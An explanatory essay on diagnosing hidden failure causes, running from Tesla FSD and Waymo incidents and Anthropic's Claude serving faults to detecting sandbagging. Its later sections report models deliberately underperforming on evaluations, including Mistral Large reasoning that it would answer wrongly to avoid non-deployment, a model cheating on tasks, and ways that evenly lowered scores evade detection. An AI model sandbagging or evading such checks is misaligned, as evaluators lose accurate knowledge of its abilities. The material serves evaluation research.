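The number of miles FSD has driven in poor visibility is unknown. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be about one per million miles, while nine in a billion would be about one per hundred million. Even if the count were complete, crashes vary by chance, and nine is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about four to 17. To tell whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, the agency would also need the human crash rate in similar conditions.

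The monitor could be good even though nearly all the crashes happened without a timely warning, because drivers who get one usually avoid crashing and so don't appear in the crash records. Suppose visibility becomes dangerous 10,000 times, and drivers crash 0.01% of the time after a timely warning and 9% of the time without one. With a monitor that gives a timely warning 99% of the time, there will be about ten crashes, nine of them without a timely warning. With one that does so only half the time, there will be about 450, almost all without a timely warning. The share of crashes without a timely warning is at least 90% in both cases, even though the second monitor fails fifty times as often.

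Tesla's update to the monitor is also hard to judge from these crashes. The company began developing it the day after reporting the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six. Engineers may also have designed the update with some of these crashes in mind, in which case new crashes would be a fairer test. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March 2026 the agency did not know which cars had the update.

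The July 2026 information request would fill some of these gaps.

| Missing figure | Request number | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with FSD and by hand | 2 | Miles in poor visibility, and all miles before July 2024 |
| How long the monitor takes to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver | 7 | How often this is too long on real roads |
| How far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare | 8 | How often drivers meet each condition |
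| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to the crash | 9 | Alerts on drives that ended safely |
| How often the monitor is right, misses poor visibility or gives a false alarm | 15 and 16 | Whether it fails in the same cases where FSD misses a vehicle |

The gap in the last row matters most for estimating how often both safeguards fail. Tesla could fill it by replaying recorded drives, finding the moments when FSD lost track of a vehicle in poor visibility, and counting how often the monitor had already given a warning. This would measure the conditional probability directly and include drives that didn't end in a crash.

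False alarms matter because a monitor can catch more real problems just by issuing more warnings. Suppose visibility is dangerous in 1% of the minutes driven, and the monitor issues an alert in 95% of those minutes but also in 5% of the others. Only about 16% of its alerts would be genuine, and drivers might learn to ignore them. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the dangerous minutes. For this reason, NHTSA asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and about any trade-offs Tesla observed.

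Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those for details of each crash and for changes that reduced false alarms. Press reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor a decision to close the case. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so some of the missing figures may never become public.

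### Seven thousand dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals on major roads. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and can ask remote staff to confirm what they plan to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the taxis successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

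But many cars requested confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overcrowded streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described cars that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking other Waymo cars.

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten staff can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 300 an hour, and few cars wait long. If a power cut raises this to 900, the queue grows by 300 requests an hour. After one hour, a car sending a new request waits 30 minutes. A smaller outage that raised the number to 500 would cause no lasting backlog, so it would give little warning of the delays a larger one could cause. Waymo reports that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

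Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem either. A single test car at a dark signal competes with almost no other cars for the remote staff's attention, and it passes if it gets a quick answer and crosses safely. Even 7,000 successful crossings are weak evidence about the queue for remote help. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, how long the delays were or how many cars stopped, so we can't calculate how often the backup failed.

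The delays show tail dependence. On an ordinary day there are enough staff for every car, so one car's wait for an answer barely helps predict another's, but once requests exceed capacity, if one car waits a long time, the next very likely will too.

The power cut was a common cause of the requests, but part of the traffic jam was probably a cascade, since a stopped car can trap the cars behind it. If staff answered requests in the order they arrived, they might help a car that was still blocked before helping the car blocking it. Smith suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

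Before adding Waymo's account to his article, Smith also considered other explanations, including that the power cut had disabled wireless communications, so the cars couldn't reach the remote staff at all. Waymo's account supports an overload of the remote staff instead, but a future outage could cause both problems, and hiring more staff would not help cars that had lost their connection. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for both problems.

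### Reducing the load on the backup

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, directed cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Its longer-term fix was to send every car more information about regional outages, so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests without requiring more staff. In the invented example, the backlog would stop growing if the cars sent a third fewer requests.

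But fewer confirmations mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The company would have to count how often staff corrected a car's plan to know how much safety it loses by removing some of the checks. Most of them were probably unnecessary if staff almost never made corrections. But if staff often corrected the same mistake, many cars could now make it at once, because the cars share software.

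Waymo published its account three days after the outage, too soon to show whether the fix worked. During the outage, police in San Francisco had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and others entered closed freeway lanes. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not be enough if the cars also misread the police directing traffic, though the recall doesn't show that the updated cars would fail in another outage.

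The freeway failures are a reason to be cautious about software fixes in general. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software to reduce them. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. A convincing test of the power-cut fix would combine dark traffic signals, police directing traffic and unreliable connections, with enough cars to overload the remote staff.

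## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026: finding the shared condition

NHTSA and Waymo knew which conditions to examine, because fog and dark traffic signals are easy to recognize. When users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about poor answers in August 2025, neither they nor Anthropic knew what the bad answers had in common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the bad answers to three separate faults in the systems that ran the models.

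Customers could reach Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The models ran on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Two people asking the same model the same question could therefore get answers from different machines running different code.

### What went wrong

On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

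Once a server had answered one message, it usually answered the follow-up messages too. At the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16%, choosing a new server for every message would have misrouted at least one message in about 83% of ten-message conversations. Always keeping the same server would have misrouted all ten messages in 16% of conversations and none in the others. The real system was closer to the second pattern, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

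A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. To write each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

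The remaining fault affected how the software chose a token once it had the probabilities. The software normally discards the least likely tokens and picks at random from the rest, favoring the more likely ones. To save time, it found the most likely tokens with an approximate method, which should have made mistakes only about very unlikely ones. But a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token.

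Suppose the office assistant is naming the party that pays for late delivery and gives "supplier" a probability of 96%, "buyer" 3% and everything else 1%. If the software drops "supplier", the assistant will write "buyer" three times out of four. The answer would look like a misreading of the contract, even though the model had given the correct party the highest probability.

A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the compiler fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens highest. It added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and certain model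 configurations. It could also come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether a debugging tool was on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a successful retry didn't show that the system was sound.

### Why ordinary tests missed the faults

Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of bad servers also has little effect on an average. The table shows this for the misrouted requests, assuming that the right servers give a bad answer 5% of the time and the wrong ones 30%. Both of these rates are invented, but the shares of misrouted requests come from Anthropic.

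| Period | Servers | Requests | Bad answers | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Right | 9,920 | 496 | 5% |
| Early August | Wrong | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Early August | All | 10,000 | 520 | 5.2% |
| Worst hour | Right | 8,400 | 420 | 5% |
| Worst hour | Wrong | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| Worst hour | All | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |

In early August, a tester comparing overall quality before and after the fault would need about 190,000 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 5.2%. A tester comparing the two kinds of server would need only about 35 answers from each. The same table shows why engineers should compare rates rather than count complaints. In early August, 95% of the bad answers came from the right servers because those servers handled nearly all the requests.

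Tests also have to pass through the faulty part of the system. An evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change.

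### Sorting failures into groups

To find a hidden condition, engineers can label each answer with its date, model, service, chip and server, then compare failure rates between groups. Where possible, the groups should differ in only one label. For example, if TPUs mostly ran a weaker model, they would seem to give worse answers even if the chips were working properly.

Sorted in this way, the faults in Anthropic's account look quite different from one another.

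| Fault | Models affected | Main dates in 2025 | Amazon's and Google's services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Unaffected |
| Lost likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku, to September 12 for Opus 3 | Unaffected |

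Dates alone would not have separated the faults, since two began within about a day of each other and a third became much worse that week. Which model had a fault was a better clue. Haiku 3.5 had only the lost-token fault, and Anthropic noticed that fault there first. Sonnet 4 may have had all three, and Anthropic could never reproduce the lost-token fault in it. Which service had the faults was also informative, because a weakness in the models themselves should have appeared on Amazon's and Google's services as well.

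Some users had accused Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality. Anthropic replied that it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load. Grouping the faults by time of day could test the accusation, since answers should be worse at busy times and better at night if Anthropic were saving computing power. Outsiders lack the records to check this, but the differences between services and models fit Anthropic's explanation better than the accusation.

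Once engineers find the shared condition, they know which other answers to distrust. Suppose the invented rates above apply and follow-ups always go to the same server. In the worst hour, one bad answer raises the probability that the next answer in that conversation is bad from 9% to 18%. That probability rises to 30% if the engineers learn that the conversation was on a wrong server, and drops to 5% if they learn it was on a right one. The company with the office assistant would need to recheck every answer from a misrouted conversation, including sums that nobody had questioned, but could leave other conversations alone.

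The fault that produced the stray characters could in principle also have produced a wrong digit in a payment, which is harder to spot than a Thai word in an English contract summary. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, which would catch the Thai word but not the digit, so a wider check is needed.

Other models that use the same faulty component are suspect too, even if nobody has complained about them. Anthropic removed the lost-token code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but from Opus 3 only on September 12, after users reported similar symptoms. That same day, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic was more cautious with Sonnet 4 and removed the code even though it hadn't reproduced the fault. That was sensible, because the fault was so erratic that failing to reproduce it was weak evidence of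 its absence.

### Claude Code in April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were again the cause, but this time all were in the product around the model. They also affected two related products, Cowork and a toolkit for building agents.

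The API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude directly, was unaffected. Because the API used the same models and servers, a fault in either was unlikely. The cause was more likely to be something Claude Code added, such as its default settings, its standing instructions or its handling of earlier messages. Anthropic gives no figures for the API's quality, so outsiders have to take its word that the API was unaffected.

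On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It made this trade deliberately, after its own tests showed slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks.

A change on March 26 was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used tools oddly. Anthropic believes the same bug also explains seemingly unrelated complaints that usage allowances were running out too fast, because the deletions prevented the system from reusing stored work.

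On April 16, Anthropic told the models to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made their code worse.

The dates in Anthropic's account can be arranged to show which changes could explain a complaint.

| Date of the complaint, 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort |
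| March 26 to April 7 | Lower effort, and lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| April 8 to 10 | Lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| April 11 to 15 | None, if the user had installed the update |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limits |

Many users would have experienced this as one long decline, although the causes changed. A single complaint from April 13 might come from someone who had not updated the program, or reflect an ordinary mistake, but several from users who had updated would suggest a fourth cause.

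Users' records helped show that something had changed. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although Anthropic did not confirm all her claims. But session records alone can't show whether the model or the product had become worse. To find out, someone would have to give the same tasks to the same model through the API.

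Anthropic's tests again missed the relevant conditions. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug. The bug also occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests without that break would never have triggered it. Once Anthropic began looking for the bug, it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

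Anthropic found the harm from the length limits by removing lines from the instructions and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This method, called *ablation*, tests cause and effect, as steering does, but it doesn't show that the length limits would have done harm alongside different instructions.

### Three services down at once

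On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. The times below come from the companies' status pages, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
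|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, more errors later | A routing error |

Ticong calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's outage to the end of Claude's. But OpenAI put in a fix for its routing error after 34 minutes and recorded the later errors on its status page as another period of trouble. The routing error itself may therefore have overlapped with the other two services' problems for much less than 93 minutes.

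No company has confirmed a common cause. The evidence for one is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was renting one of SpaceX's data centers, in Memphis. A failure there could plausibly have stopped both services, but the reports don't identify the affected partners, and Anthropic's "infrastructure issue" could have been somewhere else.

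ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, and OpenAI gave a different explanation, a routing error. This could have been a cascade, in which people who couldn't use Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, as requests from many cars overloaded Waymo's staff. But nothing in OpenAI's explanation points to this, and a routing error can easily happen without a surge in users.

Coincidence is also more likely than it may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that each service has 30 independent three-hour outages a year. If outages are equally likely at any hour, all three services will be down together about once a century. If outages happen only during 2,000 working hours a year, when use is heavy and engineers are making changes, this will happen about once every five or six years. Busy hours would then be a shared condition that makes each outage more likely, even though each has its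 own immediate cause.

Anthropic could test the Memphis explanation by sorting the failed Claude requests by data center. If nearly all were handled in Memphis and began failing when Grok did, a common cause would be very likely. If requests handled elsewhere failed at the same rate, a failure confined to Memphis could not fully explain the faults, unless it had overloaded the other data centers.

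A company that keeps a second AI provider as a backup has to ask where both providers run their models, since competing models may run in the same building. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a task to check that staff can finish the work with the backup. This test would reveal missing passwords or incompatible software, but the backup could pass it every time and still go down in the same outage as the main model.

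## Testing whether a model's failure is genuine

The fault in Anthropic's software sometimes made Claude give a wrong answer even though the model had ranked the right one highest. A low test score can similarly understate a model's ability. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, and it solves only 10% of the practice problems. The model may lack the skill, but it's also possible that the prompt was poor, a tool was broken, or the model was *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A developer who mistakes any of the other causes for a lack of skill may release the model with too few safeguards.

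*Capability elicitation* is testing meant to get a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects inability. The model's other results under the same condition help explain a low score.

| Cause of the low score | What to expect on other tasks | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Easier problems of the same kind go better | Give more time and better tools, which should change little |
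| Poor prompt | Unrelated tasks with the same prompt also go badly | Reword the prompt |
| Broken tool | Every task that needs the tool goes badly, even easy ones | Repair the tool and rerun |
| Sandbagging | Tasks the model has a reason to fail go worse than equally hard ones | Keep the questions but remove the reason |

### Obstacles that many tasks share

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published guidelines for sorting failures (METR, 2024). It calls a failure *spurious* if it has little to do with ability and a small fix would remove it. Examples are a missing file, a token limit that ends the run too soon, and a bug that cuts off the instructions. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also notes that a fix for one task could cause trouble in another. For example, an agent that checks every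 step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR says a fix for a spurious failure should work on nearly all tasks, though it described its categories of failure as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. If so, the obstacle is a common cause of failure, and removing it should change the estimate for every task where it occurred.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, and a short token limit cuts off 40 of the runs, which all fail. The model passes 36 of the other 60, so its score is 36%. The tester raises the limit and reruns ten of the 40, and five succeed. The tester then estimates that about half of the remaining 30 would also succeed, which raises the estimated score for the whole test to 56%. The 24 runs that failed without reaching the limit still count as failures. Counting all 40 interrupted runs as successes would give 76%, which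 is too high because some would have failed anyway.

For example, in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), two Claude models wrote programs to evaluate other AI agents. Sonnet 4.5's programs ran successfully in 26 of 40 attempts, compared with 25 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Nine of Sonnet's 14 failures occurred because a testing library ran its checks in parallel by default, while Sonnet's code could only run them one at a time. All nine programs worked once the researchers changed that setting. This would raise Sonnet's success rate from 65% to 87.5%, while Haiku's would stay at 62.5% because none of its failures came from the setting.

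Those nine failures may not have been spurious, since Sonnet had access to up-to-date documentation and still missed the requirement. The higher figure better estimates Sonnet's ability to design an evaluation, while the lower one is more useful to someone who plans to run its code unchanged.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers who wrongly treat failures as spurious will overestimate a model. Their estimate can also depend heavily on how they score one shared behavior. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Neither rule shows whether the model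 could have done those tasks without cheating. Rerunning them with the loopholes closed would be more informative.

Sometimes a tester can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do.

### Adding noise to the weights

Sandbagging is harder to fix than a missing file because the tester may not know what is lowering the score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed making small random changes to the model's weights. These changes usually lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, they may raise the score by disrupting whatever causes the underperformance before they do much harm to the ability itself.

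Tice and colleagues increased the noise in 100 small steps, stopping at the level beyond which models became incoherent. They repeated this with five random patterns and calculated

improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The experiments tested eight open models on school science, general knowledge, mathematics and hazardous knowledge. Most of the sandbagging models were prompted to answer wrongly. Two had been fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and Mistral Large was given a reason to do badly but no instruction to do so. The table gives some of the results.

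| Model and test | Reason for sandbagging | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

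The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every pair tested. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. But the margin was sometimes thin, since the lowest ratio for a sandbagging model was 1.18 and the highest for an honest one was 1.14.

Noise can produce a high ratio without recovering hidden knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 implies that it started below 10%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Noise that merely made the model guess among four options would therefore have more than doubled its score. Guessing can't explain the mathematics results, because a guess is rarely right there.

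Mistral Large is the most realistic case, because nobody told it to underperform. While looking for its test, it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 67% of 30 problems, while two copies with added noise solved all 30. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer wrongly to stay below the threshold, so someone reading that reasoning could have detected the deliberate failure without adding noise.

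### The UK auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute later tried adding noise to models built to be harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of them were, named Cedar and Oak. Cedar did badly on many tasks by imitating a smaller model, and Oak did badly only on computer-security puzzles. Both did much better when given a password, which showed they had the ability. The other three models were honest, though two of these had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

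The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading answers, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while tossing a coin would be expected to get two or three right.

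The auditors made one of their mistakes on Yew, a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. They could see that Yew was large, so they expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

Taylor and colleagues tested noise after the game, when they already knew the answers. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (spread 0.076) where it was performing well. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the others. A positive result would then multiply the odds of sandbagging by less than two.

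Taylor and colleagues found ratios of about 2 in models prompted to underperform, so they agree with Tice and colleagues about such models. The two groups disagree about models trained to underperform, perhaps partly because the highest possible ratio depends on how much accuracy a model hides. Full recovery gives a ratio of 2 if the model hides half of its accuracy, but only 1.25 if it hides a fifth. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* also reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in an experiment that involved repeated fine-tuning.

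The table compares noise with the other methods in the study.

| Method | On the sandbagging models | On honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little improvement in Cedar, more in Oak | Often as much improvement as in Cedar |
| Deception probes | High scores for Cedar, no use for Oak | An odd habit set them off in one model |
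| Adding noise | Small and inconsistent improvement | Usually a slightly smaller improvement |
| Training on one correct solution | Full recovery wherever they sandbagged | Sometimes 10 points or more of improvement |

Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, here to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave the right answer about Cedar during the game, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

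Training on one correct solution was the most effective method, though the auditors ran out of time to try it during the game. The training raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training probably taught Oak something as well as removing the sandbagging. Training also brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves.

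The auditors also checked whether training a model on one task improved its scores on others. Training Cedar on a single science solution raised its score by 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 points at tic-tac-toe, as we would expect if one cause had lowered all three scores. But training an honest model on a coding problem also raised its score on reasoning questions by 10 points, so improvement on other tasks is weak evidence of sandbagging. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out sandbagging, since training Oak on other tasks barely changed its score on the security puzzles.

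Asking a model whether it failed on purpose is not reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confirmed 3 of 11 statements about its own sandbagging, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly confirmed 6.

### Unexpected patterns of right and wrong answers

A tester who can't alter the weights can still look at which questions a model gets wrong. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is from the results of many test-takers. It then gives the probability that a model with ability θ (theta) answers a question correctly:

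P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a model has an ability of 0, and a test has two easy questions with b = −2 and two hard ones with b = 2. With a = 1, the model has an 88% chance on each easy question and a 12% chance on each hard one. There are two very different ways to score two out of four:

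Only the easy questions right: 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.60

Only the hard questions right: 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0002

Among models that score exactly two, only about one in 3,200 would do so by getting just the hard ones right. A *person-fit statistic* turns this into a single number:

fit = (log-probability of the answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

The first pattern has a fit of 0.7 and the second −5.4. A strongly negative fit means the answers are very unusual for a model of that ability.

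In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested this on harmful requests, counting a safe response as a right answer. They made models look safer than usual by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the cutoff so that 10% of ordinary models would fall below it. The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% of runs in which it was extra cautious only after a trigger phrase.

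Even with these rates, a flag is a reason for further tests, not proof that a model is behaving selectively. If one model in 20 behaved selectively and the statistic flagged 90% of those, only about a third of all flagged models would be behaving selectively.

An odd pattern can have several innocent explanations:

- The model may have memorized the answers to some hard questions. METR advises testers to look for specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from a published solution.
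- The easy questions may demand a strict format. Compressed models often failed to produce valid JSON when they could still give the answer.
- The test may be in another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 21% to 27% of questions in a general-knowledge test changed in relative difficulty between English and five other languages.
- A weak model may have guessed well. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found that weak models had more anomalous patterns in medical tests, often because of scattered successes on very hard questions.

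The difficulty ranking may also be wrong for the model being tested. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models differ systematically in which questions favor them. A new operating condition can increase these differences. When Li and colleagues combined many questions in one prompt, the questions on which one model lost accuracy poorly predicted those on which another did. The tester therefore needs a ranking from similar models under the same condition, and should test reworded versions of the surprising questions before drawing a conclusion.

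Multiple-choice tests allow two other checks. The first is whether the model scores below chance. A model that scores 10 out of 100 on four-option questions has probably recognized many of the right answers and avoided them, since guessing would almost never score that low. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that this check failed to catch small models told to underperform. Llama-3-8B instead favored certain letters, choosing E or F in 58% of its answers, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). The second check, comparing how often a model chooses each letter with and without the suspected reason to sandbag, would have revealed this change. Shuffling the options then shows whether the model is choosing by letter or by content.

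### A model that lowers every score

The main objection to pattern tests is that a model could lower all its scores evenly. In the formula, a model with ability 2 that always performs as if its ability were 0 has the same probability of giving each answer as an honest model with ability 0, so no statistic based on the answers alone could tell them apart.

The evidence largely supports this objection. The person-fit statistic flagged only 35% of runs when the extra caution applied to every question, compared with at least 90% when the caution was selective. Cedar's answers also looked so much like a weaker model's that the auditors found nothing suspicious in them.

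Evaluators can respond by comparing a model's current ability with its earlier ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and compared it with an earlier estimate, which flagged 84% of the evenly cautious runs. Together with the person-fit statistic, this test caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, though using two tests makes a false alarm more likely. The method needs an honest earlier result, which a new model may not have. Compressing the model or running it on a faulty server can also shift the estimate. All of these models were following a prompt, so a model trained to underperform may be harder to catch.

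Another approach keeps the questions the same and changes the model's reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) first gave models a plain test, then instructed them to underperform on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It counted only questions that the same model had already answered correctly, which makes inability a much less likely explanation for a wrong answer. A tester should also repeat the plain test, as Li and colleagues did, to allow for lucky successes. This design shows that a model is willing to sandbag in such a situation, but it can't establish that the model did so on an earlier evaluation.

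Developers can also try to remove the underperformance without identifying its cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend training a model on correct solutions to the kind of task being tested, because this recovers ability lost to a poor prompt as well as to sandbagging. They warn that models trained to hide an ability unless given a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Open-ended work such as research may also have no correct solution to train on. Oak's results also mean that developers have to train on each dangerous kind of task, since training that raises scores in science or ordinary coding could leave a hacking ability hidden.

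## Red-teaming: where to look next and how many failures remain

*Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions under which a system fails. Once a tester has confirmed that a failure is genuine, they must decide what to test next. The choice depends on whether the red team wants to find as many failures as possible, so that the developer can fix them, or to learn how often the system will fail in ordinary use, so that the developer can decide whether to release it.

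In the office assistant example, the addition task had a 0.16 chance of failing on long contracts before any test, and a 0.46 chance after the assistant misread the clause. Suppose a task under any untested condition, such as poor scans, also has a 0.16 chance of failing. A tester looking for failures should then stay with long contracts, where the next test is nearly three times as likely to find one. If the assistant succeeds on another long-contract task, the chance falls only to 0.36, and a second success lowers it to 0.24. After a third success in a row it is 0.15, slightly below the chance under an untested condition, and the tester should switch to one of those.

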